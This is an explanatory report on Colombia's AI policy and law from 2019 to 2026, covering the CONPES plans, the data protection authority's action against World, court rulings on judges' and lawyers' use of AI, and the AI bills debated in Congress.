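# Colombia's AI policy from 2019 to 2026 and its position on autonomous weapons

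## The national policies of 2019 and 2025 and the ethical framework between them

Colombia has governed artificial intelligence since 2019 mainly through government planning documents, a voluntary ethical framework, an older data protection law and the rulings of its courts. Congress has debated a series of bills for a general AI law but passed none. Colombia supports a binding international treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Armed groups in Colombia attack soldiers and civilians with drones, which generally have human pilots.

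Colombia has had three presidents since 2019. Iván Duque, from the right, governed until August 2022, and his cabinet approved the first AI policy in 2019. The second, in 2025, came under Gustavo Petro, the country's first left-wing president. Abelardo de la Espriella, also from the right, took office in August 2026.

Both policies are documents of the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES), which brings together the president, the vice-president and the ministers. The National Planning Department (DNP) drafts these documents and tracks their implementation. A CONPES document assigns actions to state bodies, with dates and estimated costs, but it is not a law. Its force comes from the chain of command, since the people who approve it also run the ministries that have to carry it out. Companies and citizens are outside that chain, and only Congress, or a regulator using powers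 that Congress gave it, can impose duties on them. Even the ministries' obligations are limited, since the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019) made its targets depend on the money each body later received.

A CONPES document therefore offers little help to a person harmed by a government algorithm. The usual remedy is the tutela, a court action created by the 1991 Constitution. Anyone in Colombia can bring one to protect a fundamental right, and a judge has ten days to decide. The Constitutional Court can then select the case for review.

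### CONPES 3975: a digitisation policy with an AI chapter

The council approved the first policy, CONPES 3975, on 8 November 2019. Its diagnosis was mostly about computers and the internet in general. Colombia had fallen from 49th place in 2014 to 58th of 63 countries in a world ranking of digital competitiveness, and from 31st to 61st between 2010 and 2018 in the UN's e-government index. A ministry survey of 3,011 firms found that two thirds had nobody in charge of information technology, and most of those firms said their business did not require it. About 88 per cent did not use AI.

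CONPES had less evidence on AI itself. It cited a forecast that the technology could add at least 4.5 per cent a year to Colombia's output for a decade, which looks far too optimistic in hindsight, and it raised concerns about workers in routine jobs. It also acknowledged that Colombia had signed up to the OECD's AI principles in May 2019 but had not begun to implement them.

The policy had four objectives: to lower the barriers to digital technology in firms and the state, to create conditions for digital innovation, to train people, and to prepare the country for AI. Twenty-one of its 63 actions fell under the AI objective, though some of these, such as opening a site for a start-up campus, were only loosely connected with AI. The other 42 actions covered electronic invoices, telework, 5G networks, shared medical records and the digitisation of archives, and included some AI in school and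 university programmes.

The budget had the same emphasis. The council put the total at 121,619 million pesos, roughly US$36 million at the time. The Education Ministry accounted for 46 per cent, the ministry of information technology (MinTIC) for 33 per cent, and the tax authority, which was building the invoice platform, for 13 per cent. Colciencias, the research agency that later became the science ministry (Minciencias), was supposed to open a permanent line of finance for AI research, draw up a plan to move AI knowledge into companies and recruit foreign experts, but the cost table has a dash beside its name for every year. Presumably the money was to come from its ordinary budget, but nobody set any aside for this work.

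The plan came with fourteen principles for AI, which read as a programme for building an industry. Colombia was to become a laboratory for an AI market, favour innovations that create new markets, attract foreign talent, give universities a role in the market, open up data, and make the state a large customer. Other principles covered training, evidence on the future of work, consensus between sectors, exchange with foreign institutions, and AI that reaches poor and rural people. Only one was chiefly about ethics and security. Two concerned regulation. The first was that the state should experiment with new forms of regulation, and the second was that any rule affecting AI should come with evidence that intervention was needed. The second put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to regulate, when Colombia had hardly any data on how anyone used AI.

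The 2019 policy expired at the end of 2022. The best available assessment of it is a brief one in its successor, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025). The council called the 2019 policy a significant advance and said it had never dealt with how to govern AI, but did not report how many of its actions were completed.

Some results can still be traced. The government published the ethical framework that the policy had ordered. In 2020 it approved policies on digital security and on technology in schools, both of which match actions in the plan. In 2021 the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce (SIC), which enforces the data protection law, opened a "sandbox" in which companies could design AI projects under its guidance and build privacy in from the start. The sandbox closed in 2022. A mission of ten international experts worked in 2021 and 2022 on gender, sustainability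 and the future of work.

General digitisation went more slowly than planned. In 2023, 111 state bodies used X-Road, the platform through which such bodies were meant to exchange data, and CONPES found no record of private firms using it. The 2025 plan repeated several of the 2019 AI tasks in a new form. The 2019 plan included an international council of AI experts, due by October 2020, and guidelines on data trusts (bodies that manage shared data on behalf of the people it describes), due by December 2020. The 2025 plan includes a national council of AI experts, due in 2025, and a data trust, due by 2026. The tasks are not identical, but their similarity suggests that Colombia still lacked a working expert council and working data trusts.

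### The Ethical Framework of 2021

In the 2019 policy CONPES gave MinTIC and the Presidency until November 2020 to design an ethical framework for every AI system that anyone deployed in the country. The brief was fairly exact. The two offices had to follow the OECD's principles and hold working groups with scientists and academics. They had to treat separately the ethics of data, the ethics of algorithms and the conduct of the people who build and run the systems. Six ideas were compulsory:

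- justice
- transparency
- freedom
- responsibility
- inclusion
- the role of human rights

Each principle also had to come with concrete mechanisms for putting it into practice, which was the most ambitious part of the brief.

The government published the Ethical Framework in March 2021, four months late. It contains recommendations for the public sector and mechanisms that organisations can use to apply the principles, all of them voluntary. Decree 1263 of 2022 repeated part of this material in its guidelines for state bodies.

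Suppose a ministry wants a model that ranks households applying for a subsidy. Under those guidelines, its officials should first ask whether they need AI at all, or whether a simple income rule would do as well. They should then check the plan against the ethical recommendations. Transparency would mean telling families that a model scored them. Inclusion would mean checking who is missing from the data. Only 36.5 per cent of households with indigenous members have internet access, so a model trained on online applications would have little data on them. The officials should next analyse the risks, including how many eligible families the model would reject and how those families would find out. They should document their decisions throughout the life of the system, which would matter if a rejected family brought a tutela and a judge asked who set the threshold. Finally, they should train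 the staff who will use the scores.

This is sensible advice, but nobody checks whether officials follow it. CONPES concluded in 2025 that Colombia had no tools to encourage, verify or measure use of the Framework's mechanisms. It also noted that the Framework predates the boom in generative AI.

There is little evidence on how agencies use AI. In the state's annual management questionnaire for 2022, 1,119 of 5,034 public bodies reported using AI in digital innovation. Three of the form's 436 fields dealt with AI, the bodies assessed themselves, and some of the examples they gave were not AI. Separately, the researchers Gutiérrez and Muñoz Cadena identified 113 automated decision systems in the public sector. Neither source shows that an agency changed or dropped a system because of the Ethical Framework. Some may have done so, but the state did not collect the information needed to establish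 this.

### The second policy takes shape

In February 2024 Minciencias launched an AI roadmap with five "innovation routes", including one on education and research and another on emerging industries. The roadmap also called for governance structures and ethical audits, but it only set a direction, and the full policy came a year later.

By August 2024 the DNP had a second draft, CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), which according to a footnote was not final until the council approved it. The drafters consulted about 150 representatives of different sectors in more than 15 technical meetings and collected over 200 proposals for action. The council approved the policy as CONPES 4144 on 14 February 2025.

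Its diagnosis is far more about AI than the one of 2019, and the figures are poor:

- Colombia ranked 48th of 62 countries in the Global AI Index for 2023, with 1.3 points out of 100 for research, development and innovation.
- Colombians filed one AI patent application between 2019 and 2023, against 305 in Brazil and 86 in Mexico.
- Private investment in AI came to US$35 million in 2022. Brazil's was US$769 million.
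- About 12 per cent of firms had put AI to use in 2020, most of them large.
- Some 36 per cent of households had no internet. In the poorest fifth of households the share was 63 per cent, in the richest 7 per cent.

Colombia does well in these rankings where the score depends largely on having strategies and rules, and badly where it depends on having researchers and companies. This pattern deserves more attention than CONPES gave it. In the 2023 Latin American AI index, Colombia scored 73 out of 100 for governance and 35 for research and adoption. The government readiness index by the consultancy Oxford Insights shows a similar gap, with 75 for governance and 35 for the technology sector.

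### What CONPES 4144 orders

The 2025 policy has six axes: ethics and governance, data and infrastructure, research and innovation, skills, risk mitigation, and the use of AI by the state, firms and regions. MinTIC and Minciencias lead it.

| | CONPES 3975 (2019) | CONPES 4144 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Digital transformation, with AI as one of four objectives | AI |
| Actions | 63, of which 21 under the AI objective | 106 |
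| Estimated cost | COP 121,619 million | COP 479,273 million |
| Average per action | about COP 1,930 million | about COP 4,520 million |
| Final year | 2022 | 2030 |
| Place of risk | No objective of its own | One of the six axes |

The new total, a little under US$120 million at the exchange rate of early 2025, is four times the old one. It covers about twice as many years, so yearly funding roughly doubles before inflation. Not all of the money goes to AI in the strict sense. The line on connectivity alone has ten actions, including rules for radio spectrum and a guide to the permits for laying telecommunications networks in areas of ecological importance. There is a case for including these actions, since a village without internet cannot use AI, but they would have fit equally well in the 2019 policy.

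The two policies differ most on risk. In 2019 CONPES treated it mainly as a matter of jobs, cybersecurity and ethical principles, and warned against excessive regulation. The 2025 policy defines risk as the combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. It sets out six lines of action, covering digital security, lost jobs, privacy, intellectual property, inequality and the environment, and physical and mental harm. Its examples include a chess-playing robot that broke a seven-year-old's finger and a 433 per cent rise in deepfake fraud incidents in Colombia, reported for the first quarter of 2024. None of the six lines is devoted to the loss of human control over very capable systems.

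The proposed measures are mild compared with the problems in the diagnosis. The headings of three of the six lines begin with "monitor", and a CONPES document cannot oblige a company to test or withdraw a product. The Presidency's strategy to make the public aware of false information from AI systems also has an odd timetable, running from 2028 to 2030. Image and voice generators have improved so fast since 2024 that people will have lived with convincing fakes for years before the campaign begins.

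### From action to result

Every action has a responsible body and a date, which makes it possible to follow a few of them.

The most important one for governance required the Presidency's administrative department to define a model for governing AI, put it into operation and then formalise it through a legal instrument, all during 2025. Until then, coordination rested on an informal committee that the Presidency, the DNP, two ministries and the foreign ministry had set up in 2023. *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política* (2026), an August column by Harold Castilla Devoz in Semana, lists Colombia's AI achievements and mentions no such instrument. A column is weak evidence that none exists, but a formal governance model for AI would have been an obvious achievement to include.

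Two smaller actions assigned to the DNP are better documented. One was to create an official statistic of digital poverty in 2025, with a first measurement in 2026 and a review of the method every two years. The Departamento Nacional de Planeación's *Informe al Congreso Sector Planeación 2024-2025* (2025) lists the formulation of a digital poverty index as part of the department's work. The other was to set up a network for data analytics in the public sector during 2025. By March 2026 the state's school of public administration, ESAP (2026), was advertising Renadia, a DNP network where officials share data projects, train and avoid duplicating each other's work. This is very probably the same network, though the DNP may have had it in mind before the policy existed.

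Other agencies have also started to draw on the policy. Colombia Compra Eficiente's *Diagnóstico sobre la Contratación Pública de Soluciones Tecnológicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), the state procurement agency's study of how public bodies buy AI, takes its opening argument for the technology from CONPES 4144. The plan also covers fields with their own political debates, such as defence, where it requires the Defence Ministry to produce an AI strategy by 2026.

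For formal monitoring, state bodies report indicators for their actions twice a year, and the DNP grades each action against its target for that year. According to IDEAM's *Informe de seguimiento CONPES*, an internal review by the national weather and environment institute, an action counts as up to date in June if it has reached at least half of the year's target. This identifies a ministry that has done nothing but is much less useful for measuring effects. If the target is a published guide, the ministry meets it on publication, even if nobody reads the guide.

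Even these grades are hard to find for CONPES 4144. Castilla wrote in Semana eighteen months after the policy's approval that it had no public progress report. Without one, there is no overall figure for how many of the 106 actions the responsible bodies completed in 2025 or 2026, or for how much of the 479,273 million pesos they spent.

### Documents or a policy?

Castilla also argues that Colombia has documents that describe but no policy that "decides and pays". His best evidence is the budget of Minciencias, one of the two ministries leading the policy, which falls from about 267,000 million pesos in 2025 to a little over 120,000 million in the draft budget for 2026. The drop is larger than the average yearly cost of all of CONPES 4144. He adds that Colombia spends around 0.3 per cent of its output on research and development, against an OECD average of 2.71 per cent, that 21,343 school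 sites have no internet, and that teachers still have no binding guidance from the Education Ministry on AI in the classroom.

The first half of his test seems too harsh. CONPES 4144 does decide who must do what and by when, and at least two of the DNP's own tasks appear to have progressed. These were among the easier ones, since an index and a network of officials need neither a new law nor much money. He is right about funding. The cost figure in a CONPES document is only indicative and appropriates no money, so each body has to find the money in its own budget every year. The policy is in trouble whatever its text contains, because its lead science ministry stands to lose more than half its funds in the policy's second year.

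In his inaugural speech, President De la Espriella promised to bring Colombia into the "fourth industrial revolution" and to prioritize teaching AI, programming, data science and robotics. Castilla approved of the direction but noted that the speech contained no figure, target or budget. His account mentions neither a commitment to CONPES 4144 nor a plan to replace it. A CONPES document does not lapse when the president changes, so the 2025 document remains official policy until the council amends or replaces it. The reports for the second half of 2026 will be the first that ministries prepare under the new president.

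## Rules already in force: the data protection authority and the courts

Companies have no legal duty to follow CONPES 4144, but they must comply with Law 1581 of 2012, which protects personal data whatever technology they use. A company that records people's faces without their permission, for example, breaks that law. Law 1581 and the rulings of the higher courts account for most of the concrete consequences that anyone in Colombia has faced over AI, including the closure of a business, the annulment of court decisions and a fine for a lawyer.

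### Law 1581 and its limits

Under the law, an organisation generally needs a person's prior, express and informed authorisation to use their personal data. It must state a purpose and keep to it, and people can ask at any time what it does with their data. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which includes data on health, political views and biometrics such as fingerprints, faces and irises. An organisation may use such data only in a few situations listed in the law, usually with explicit authorisation, which the person is free to refuse.

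The SIC can investigate, order corrections, impose fines and suspend an organisation's data processing for up to six months. If sensitive data are involved, it can close the operation permanently. Article 23 of the law caps a fine at 2,000 monthly minimum wages, or roughly US$700,000 at the 2025 wage, which is a small sum for a large technology company. The same article limits these sanctions to private parties. When a ministry breaks the law, the SIC has to pass the case to the Procuraduría, the inspector general's office, which disciplines public officials. The SIC maintains that the law also applies to companies abroad, but its power to close operations has little effect on a company with no staff, shops or equipment in Colombia.

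### Circular 002 of 2024

On 21 August 2024, the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) explained how data protection law applies to AI in *Circular 2 de 2024* (2024). Its ten instructions apply to anyone under the SIC's supervision who uses personal data to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. The law firm Dentons pointed out in *New External Circular No. 002 issued by the SIC* (2024) that a circular is not a law as such. It still has legal weight because Article 17 of Law 1581 requires organisations that control personal data to follow the SIC's instructions.

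The first instruction is a test in four parts. Suppose the manager of an office block in Bogotá wants to replace entry cards with face recognition:

1. **Suitability.** The processing must be able to achieve its aim. Cameras can recognise registered tenants, so the plan probably passes for them, though it does little about a courier who has never registered.
2. **Necessity.** No milder measure may be equally effective. Most office blocks would probably fail here, because cards and a receptionist also keep strangers out. The manager would need evidence that they had not worked, such as a series of thefts with borrowed cards.
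3. **Reasonableness.** The processing must serve a constitutional purpose. The safety of the people inside would qualify. Timing their lunch breaks with the same cameras would be a different purpose and need its own justification.
4. **Proportionality in the strict sense.** The benefits must outweigh the damage to people's rights over their data. A tenant can replace a stolen card but not a face, so saving a few seconds at the door is a weak argument. A laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens would have a stronger one.

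If the plan is still viable, the manager probably also needs a privacy impact study. The SIC requires one before design and development begin whenever a system is likely to pose a high risk to people. The study has to describe each operation on the data, assess the specific risks and list the measures against them. Here it would cover where the system stores the facial templates, who deletes them when a tenant moves out, and what happens to a person whom the camera wrongly rejects. If the harm is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible, the manager must either take precautions or drop the plan.

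The security duties cover unauthorised access, manipulation, destruction, misuse and disclosure. Measures may be technical, physical, administrative or contractual, and the authorities must be able to audit them. The manager might restrict which guards can open the database and forbid the supplier from training its own products on the tenants' faces. For consent to be free, tenants who refuse the scan would also need another way in.

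These requirements are more concrete than the voluntary Ethical Framework, and the SIC can punish violations of the underlying law. Their weakness is that organisations assess themselves. Organisations must document the impact study, but the circular does not require them to publish it or send it to the SIC, which may see it only after something has gone wrong.

The circular is much harder to apply to the companies that build large AI models. The SIC holds that personal data do not become public just because anyone can find them online. It says a company needs people's prior authorisation to collect their private data from the internet, and cites its orders to LinkedIn in Resolution 71406 of 15 November 2023. Read literally, this would require a chatbot's developer to ask every Colombian whose private data appear in its training text, which is hardly feasible. The SIC also wants developers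 to use mathematical techniques that prevent the identification of individuals, and recommends differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that an analysis reveals very little about any one person. This is workable for a hospital that analyses its own records, but much less so for a developer that trains a model on a large part of the web.

### The World case

The SIC used its strongest sanction against World, formerly Worldcoin, a project that gives people a digital credential to prove they are human. To get one, a person looks into the Orb, a device that photographs the iris. The World Foundation and the developer, Tools for Humanity, started scanning in Colombia in the first half of 2024 and paid people to take part. Nearly two million users had registered by September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*,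 and World had recently opened its largest shop so far in Bogotá.

In Resolution 78798 of 3 October 2025, the SIC ordered both organisations to stop all processing of personal data in Colombia, immediately and permanently, and to delete the sensitive data they had collected, including the iris codes. Both appealed, but the SIC upheld its decision in full in Resolution 45710 of 18 June 2026 (Moss 2026, *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*). That ended the appeals within the SIC, although companies can generally still challenge such decisions in the administrative courts.

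In the more basic violations, the organisations lacked an adequate data policy, sufficient security and a procedure for people who asked about their data. Two other findings will matter more for future cases.

The first concerns payment. The SIC held that consent to biometric processing must be free, and that nobody may make it depend on "economic incentives that affect a person's will". This seems right for a scheme that offered money for iris scans in a country with widespread poverty, especially as it did not clearly explain to people what the scans were for. But the rule leaves open how small an incentive must be not to affect a person's will, so a gym that offers a discount to members who register a fingerprint cannot easily tell whether the discount is allowed.

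The second concerns anonymity. The SIC accepted encryption, pseudonyms and splitting data into fragments as legitimate safeguards, but held that biometric data are not anonymous as long as the system can single out an individual. World has to single people out because it gives each person only one credential, so it must recognise an eye it has scanned before. The same reasoning would apply to many face recognition systems whose suppliers claim to store "only a code".

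The closure shows that the SIC can act against a foreign company, at least one with shops and scanners in Colombia. The process was slow, with the first order coming at least fifteen months after scanning began and the final one more than eight months later. Verifying that a company has deleted every copy of an iris code is also much harder than checking that a shop has closed.

### The tutela with ChatGPT

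In the courts, the main AI precedent came from a dispute over health fees. In August 2022 a single mother in Cartagena, living in extreme poverty, asked her health insurer to waive the fees for her autistic son's therapies and to pay for transport. When that failed, she brought a tutela, and a municipal judge largely ruled in her favour. The insurer appealed, and the case went to a judge who sat in a labour court, according to a guide by the judiciary's governing council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024). On 30 January 2023 he upheld the decision and included a conversation with ChatGPT 3.5 in his ruling.

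The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Constitutional Court's later judgment on the case, reproduces the conversation. The judge asked four things:

- whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for therapy
- whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases
- whether the fee is a barrier to health care
- whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases

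ChatGPT's answers supported the mother on every point, with some caveats, and the judge copied them into his ruling to "extend" his arguments. The answers were poor legal research. The one about earlier rulings did not name any. The one about the exemption reached the right conclusion but apparently cited the wrong source, Law 1753 of 2015, which is the national development plan for 2014 to 2018. The Constitutional Court relied on two other laws and a decree.

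A selection panel of the Constitutional Court did not select the case for review in April 2023, and the Court took it up only after two of its judges and the Defensoría, the ombudsman's office, insisted. The Court then questioned the appeal judge and asked universities, civil society groups and OpenAI for their views. In March 2024 it consulted ChatGPT to check the questions he had asked it and its answers.

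The due process question was whether a judge or a machine had decided the case, and whether the reasons were genuine or came from a chatbot's bias or hallucinations (plausible but false statements). On 2 August 2024 the Court found no violation. The judge had stated his position, identified the constitutional rules and relevant precedent, and resolved the case before using ChatGPT. He had also protected the child's privacy by leaving out names and medical records. However, the Court found that he had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility, even though he had printed the whole exchange.

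The outcome was sensible, since the mother had a good case regardless of the chatbot, but the reasoning is weaker than it looks. The order of paragraphs in the ruling does not prove that the judge made up his mind before consulting ChatGPT, because a judge who had followed it from the start could also have put the conversation at the end. The rest of the evidence was largely his own testimony. His second question to ChatGPT, on whether judges should grant tutelas like this one, was also very close to the question he had to decide.

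The Court did not ban such tools, but it told judges and their staff to apply twelve principles: transparency, responsibility, privacy, no replacement of human reasoning, verification, risk prevention, equality, human control, ethical regulation, good practice, continuous monitoring and suitability. It also gave the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura four months from notification to issue guidance on generative AI, and ordered it to circulate the judgment and continue training judges.

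The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura sent the judgment to judicial staff throughout the country on 23 September 2024 with *Circular PCSJC24-37*. It issued the guidelines on 16 December 2024 in *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243*.

A Supreme Court ruling of February 2026 shows how the guidelines work in practice. Justice Martha Patricia Guzmán Álvarez used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to draft a summary of her decision. In a footnote, she named the tool, described her instruction to it, and confirmed that she had supplied an anonymised text and that the result had undergone human review. She cited the articles of the guidelines behind each step. Readers can therefore tell which part of the ruling AI drafted.

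### Invented citations

That ruling, the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AC739-2026* (2026), punished a lawyer for citing judgments that did not exist. His first brief contained six invented Supreme Court rulings. It also cited two real Constitutional Court judgments for points unrelated to them, including one about sewers. When the Supreme Court asked him to explain, he blamed a transcription error and filed a corrected brief with four more invented citations, which included case numbers, dates and quotations. He later admitted that they might have come from an AI program.

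On 13 February 2026 Guzmán fined him fifteen monthly minimum wages, from a range of ten to fifty, and referred him for a disciplinary investigation. The fine was near the bottom of the range because the Supreme Court had never warned lawyers about this use of AI. She warned that later offenders could face far harsher treatment. Invented citations now generally count as an abuse of procedure unless the lawyer has an objective and verifiable excuse. Using AI is not such an excuse, and in her view it makes the failure to check worse because the risk of hallucination is well known.

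Judges have had similar problems. In Sincelejo, the regional tribunal ended a debt collection case for inactivity, relying on quotations from two Supreme Court rulings. Both rulings exist, but neither contains the quoted words. The Corte Suprema de Justicia's *STC17832-2025* (2025), decided on 5 November, annulled the order and gave the tribunal 48 hours to decide again.

The Supreme Court never established that the tribunal had used AI, though people easily treat this as an AI case. The Court took the duty of careful verification from T-323 and applied it to all judicial work. That seems the better approach, since a false quotation harms the creditor equally whether a chatbot or a careless clerk produced it.

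A criminal case from Cali is more troubling than the one from Cartagena, where the judge could at least argue that he had decided before he consulted the chatbot. Before the closing arguments in a trial for sexual offences against a minor, the defence found a draft conviction in the digital case file, with an assessment of the evidence and a sentence of 18 years. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that the draft also bore signs of AI. Writing a conviction before the defence had finished its case would have been unacceptable even without AI. In ruling STP21973-2025, the Supreme Court's criminal chamber upheld the accused's right to an impartial trial.

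### Access to the state's algorithms

Another tutela concerned a citizen's request for the source code of CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app, which the authorities had refused. On 26 February 2025 the Constitutional Court ordered them to disclose it. The Court held in *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025) that public bodies must prove the harm that would justify secrecy, as the 2014 law on access to public information requires, and that these authorities had not done so. Disclosure would not endanger the app's security or its users' data, according to *Algorithmic transparency*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure. The Court also criticised the lower judges for accepting that technical complexity and legal doubt could justify a refusal.

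The Court set a standard of maximum disclosure for automated decision systems run by the state. In each case, officials must look for the option that reveals the most without disproportionately harming other rights. The standard came too late for outsiders to correct CoronApp while people depended on it, because the pandemic was over. It is more useful for systems still running, such as those that select people for subsidies.

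The judgment also ordered the inspector general (Procuraduría General de la Nación) and the ombudsman (Defensoría del Pueblo) to issue general rules, which they did on 30 September 2025 in Joint Directive 007, *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado*. Public bodies must publish information about the algorithmic systems they use. According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they must also provide either the source code or an explanation of it when someone asks for the code. Contractors must follow the directive too, and Colombia Compra Eficiente notes that contracts for such systems now need specific clauses on algorithmic transparency. These clauses may be valuable because an agency cannot hand over code that its supplier has a contractual right to keep secret.

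The choice between code and explanation is a potential loophole. An explanation helps most people more than the code would, but it comes from the agency whose work they want to check. An engineer who suspects an error needs the code, and often the data as well.

### Is existing law enough?

The SIC regards the data protection laws as neutral, meaning that they apply to AI as they do to a paper archive, and the Constitutional Court agreed in T-323. There is a good case for this view, because a special AI law would probably not have changed the result for World or for the lawyer who cited invented rulings. World lost under a 2012 statute, and the duty to check sources, which the lawyer broke, long predates chatbots.

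The opposing view is that this leaves too much uncovered. In *Regulación adaptativa de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda (2026) count more than 94 AI systems in the national government alone and argue for a framework law with regular reviews and independent audits. Several of their examples show where the current rules stop:

- The DNP maps rural roads by applying machine learning to satellite images. If the model misses the road to a village, Law 1581 is of no help, because the error involves nobody's personal data.
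- Some hospitals use a system that warns of a fall in a patient's blood pressure three to five minutes in advance. The law protects the patient's data, but contains no standard for how often the alarm may be wrong.
- The social welfare agency Prosperidad Social has a system that checks young people's documents against databases and approves or refuses their enrolment in a support programme. Personal data are plainly involved, but the SIC cannot fine a public body, and Law 1581 gives the applicant no general right to have a person review the decision.

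The second view is therefore stronger on whether systems work and how people can challenge them. A new law would not automatically solve these problems. Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda also found gaps on human oversight, appeals, independent audits and incident reports in the 2025 bills, including Bill 043, the government's proposal, which would have created a new AI authority. Duties such as impact assessments for all high-risk systems are still only proposals, in bills that members of Congress filed in July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

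Until one of them passes, the tutela has to fill much of the gap. It has worked better than one might expect, since two individual complaints led to rules for the whole judiciary and for public bodies across the state. But a young person rejected by Prosperidad Social's system can complain about the algorithm only if they know one was used. Directive 007 requires agencies to publish information about these systems, which could help a great deal if agencies comply and applicants can find the information.

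## Bills to regulate AI in Congress, 2020 to 2026

Members of Congress have tried to fill some of these gaps since 2020. So far, Congress has amended the Criminal Code but passed no general AI law. The most serious attempt, Bill 043, expired in June 2026 without a vote.

### How a bill becomes law and how it lapses

An ordinary bill must win four votes, which Colombians call debates. It needs one in a committee and one in the full chamber of the first house, then the same two in the other house. If the houses approve different texts, a joint committee reconciles them. The president then signs the bill or returns it with objections. AI bills usually go to the Sixth Committees of the Senate and the House, which deal with communications and scientific research. A committee debates a bill only after the bill's rapporteurs, the members in charge of it, publish a report with their proposed changes.

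The legislative year runs from 20 July to 20 June. Under Article 162 of the Constitution, an unfinished bill carries over to the next year only if it has passed its first debate in one of the houses, and no bill can take more than two years. Article 190 of Law 5 of 1992, which contains Congress's rules of procedure, sets the same condition for carrying a bill over (Universidad Externado de Colombia, *Boletín Informativo LexTIC*, 2026).

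Bill 043, which the government filed on 28 July 2025, lapsed on 19 June 2026 because no committee had approved it. One favourable committee vote would have kept it alive until June 2027. The article *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*, in the magazine Revista Raya, attributes the bill's end to the two-year limit, but that cannot be right, because the bill was filed and lapsed within a single legislative year. Senate Bill 044, which would ban security cameras from recording sound in premises open to the public, passed its first debate and was still pending in August 2026.

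### Six years of bills

The early bills, such as House Bill 021 of 2020 and the similarly titled Senate Bill 059 of 2023, mostly proposed public policy guidelines for AI. Others addressed a single problem. Senate Bill 091 of 2023 proposed a duty to inform people about the use of AI, and Senate Bill 130 of 2023 was meant to reconcile AI with the right to work. None of these bills became law. A later bill, 368 of 2025, dealt with autonomous weapons.

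As of March 2026, 28 pending bills dealt with AI in some way, including many besides proposals for a general AI law, according to a database at the Universidad de los Andes. The figure comes from the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor (2026), a forum on AI regulation that the university and the Externado have run since 2023.

Narrow bills have advanced further. Law 2502 of July 2025 raised the fine for impersonation by up to a third if the offender uses AI. The change probably has little practical effect, because the impersonation offence applies only where no other crime does. Someone who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her mother, for example, commits fraud, which already carries a prison sentence. A bill to add AI, programming and data science to the school subject of technology had passed its fourth debate by August 2026. Neither text creates a new authority or gives companies new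 duties, which may explain why they got so far.

### What the government proposed

The government filed its first general bill, 442, in May 2025, only weeks before the legislative year ended, and it lapsed in June. In July the ministers of science, education and information technology filed Bill 043 together with 29 members of Congress. The official journal, Gaceta del Congreso (2025), printed its text beside the rapporteurs' later changes. Like the European Union's AI Act, it sorted systems by the harm they could do:

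- Critical risk covered systems that could substantially contradict fundamental rights. The bill did not permit their general use. Its examples were subliminal manipulation that can cause serious harm, social scoring by public authorities that leads to discrimination or unjustified exclusion, and live face recognition (or other remote biometric identification) by authorities in public spaces.
- High risk covered uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, policing, the courts, essential infrastructure and public benefits.
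- A third level required only transparency. A chatbot had to identify itself as AI unless this was obvious, and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, needed a label.
- Everything else counted as minimal or no risk, with voluntary codes of conduct.

The police could still use live face recognition in urgent cases with a specific, reasoned order from a judge. The bill named the search for missing people, imminent threats and serious crimes as such cases. Looking for a kidnapped child in a bus station might qualify, but scanning every passenger every day would not. The restriction applied only to authorities, so a shopping centre with the same cameras would have come under the high-risk rules and the data protection law.

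The bill's bans were weaker than they appear. Under the bill, the authority "may" classify the three examples as critical, and there were exceptions for scientific research and technical pilots. *ABC del Proyecto de Ley*, MinCiencias' guide to the bill, described critical systems as subject to prior review "without advance prohibition". The bill also left open two questions that a member of the judiciary asked in the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor: what the criterion for a legitimate purpose would be, and whether the law allows anyone to weigh such a purpose against the core of a fundamental right.

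Minciencias would have become the national AI authority, with power to issue technical standards, list high-risk uses and set extra requirements for dangerous systems. Article 7 made its opinions on a system's risk level binding on other agencies, but Article 35 called its opinions non-binding. Agencies that already had powers to inspect and punish, such as the SIC, would have kept them. Fines could reach 3,000 monthly minimum wages, about US$1 million at the 2025 wage, and the authorities could repeat a fine for as long as the breach continued. They could also suspend activities for up to two years, or shut down a system and block access to it in Colombia.

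The bill also provided for test zones, where developers would try out systems under supervision and an approved plan. A developer would have been liable for harm to others in a test zone only if it had broken the plan, so someone injured by a system that followed the plan would have needed another basis for a claim. Outside the test zones, the bill defined civil liability as a duty to repair harm from improper or negligent use, which added little to ordinary Colombian law.

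### The subsidy model under Bill 043

Bill 043 would have imposed legal duties on a ministry that wanted to use a model to rank households for a subsidy, whereas the Ethical Framework is only advisory.

The ministry's officials would first have had to establish the system's risk level. The bill's eight high-risk areas included systems that help to grant, reduce or withdraw essential public assistance, but Minciencias still had to put the specific use on an official list after a public consultation, and the government had 24 months to regulate the details. Until then, the officials could not have been certain which rules applied.

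Before launch, the model would have needed an impact assessment covering its purpose, risks (including discrimination), measures against those risks, data quality, accuracy, transparency and human supervision. The officials would have had to examine whether the data represent households without internet, and how often the model rejects a family that qualifies. They would have had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and after any substantial modification. The banking association Asobancaria complained that the bill never defined "substantial". A new scoring formula would surely count, but a routine update of the income data might not.

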